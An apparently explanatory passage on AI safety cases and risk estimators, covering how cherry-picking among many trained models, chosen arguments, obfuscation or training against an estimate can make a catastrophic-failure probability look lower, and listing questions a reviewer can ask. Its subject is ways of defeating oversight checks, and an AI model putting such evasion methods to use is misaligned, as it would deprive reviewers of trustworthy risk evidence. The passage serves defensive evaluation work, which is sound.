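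Selection is the only explanation for some coincidences. Hilton gives the example of a possibility that takes 10 bits to specify and should occur 1% of the time. Ten bits can specify 1,024 possibilities, so about ten of them should occur by chance. Similarly, if a developer trains 1,024 models, about ten should have a fluke that has a 1% probability. If the developer presents one of those ten, a reviewer who studies only that model may find nothing that explains the fluke, because the explanation is the number of models the developer trained.

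Knowing that an argument exists also doesn't help much if obfuscation has hidden it from everyone who lacks the training record. Winer hopes that whenever the model learns a fact, that fact will also be added to the advice. For example, if a model learned that certain chemicals improve refrigerators but damage the ozone layer, the estimator could recognise a plan to use them as catastrophic, even if no human knew about the damage. He thinks that nobody could extract all such facts from a finished model, but that collecting them during training is probably feasible. This has not yet been demonstrated.

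### When a trusted search supplies the arguments

An exploitable estimator can still be useful, because a user who controls the search does not have to submit the misleading arguments an adversary would choose. Suppose a program tests all 780 pairs among the 40 conditions and submits every identity it can prove, whichever way the estimate moves. If the conditions fall into four groups of ten and the program can prove the identities, it will find all 36 links and the estimate will be 1/16. The estimator is no more robust than before, but the program has not left out any identity it could prove.

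Such a program would miss the groups of three. This is a serious error, but no one chose the omission for its effect on the estimate. Researchers can measure how often the program makes such errors by testing it on models that fail often enough to sample. Its record on those models is some guide to how it will do on the next one, but the record no longer applies if training pushes the estimate down or if a designer who knows the search rule hides a correlation among three conditions.

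This is another reason to run the search alongside training, as in the "train and explain" variant, so it can keep up with whatever training produces. Even if this doubled the cost of training, the Alignment Research Center would consider that a small expense for avoiding catastrophe. The guarantee would still hold only on average, however.

A high risk estimate from an exploitable estimator is more trustworthy than a low one when the developer wants a low figure. If the developer has searched hard for arguments that lower the estimate and still can't get it below one in a thousand, cherry-picking is unlikely to be why it is so high. A reviewer could reasonably delay a release because of that estimate, but refuse to treat an estimate of 10⁻¹² from the same estimator as sufficient grounds for approval.

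### Questions for a reviewer

1. Who chose the arguments? Ask for the search rule and find out whether anyone fixed it before seeing an estimate. Find out also whether the people running the search, or the program's scoring rule, gained from a low figure.
2. What did they withhold? Ask for a log of every argument the search found, including the unused ones, and of every model the developer trained and discarded. If nobody can show that the log is complete, start with the quantities that the estimate multiplies together as independent, and look for links between them.
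3. What did anyone optimise? If the developer trained the model against this estimate, or chose it from many candidates because its estimate was lowest, the figure is no longer independent evidence. An estimate from another method is better evidence if training never used it and there is reason to think its mistakes are different.
4. Which independent check exists, and how small a probability can it detect? Random runs can test for common failures, samples of the internal conditions can reveal some correlations, and importance sampling can go further when someone knows how to make the failure more likely. Check as well that the inputs resemble those the model will meet in use. If no check reaches the claimed probability, the safety case should claim only what the checks support. After a million random runs without a failure, that is a probability below about three in a million, even if the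 estimate is one in a trillion.
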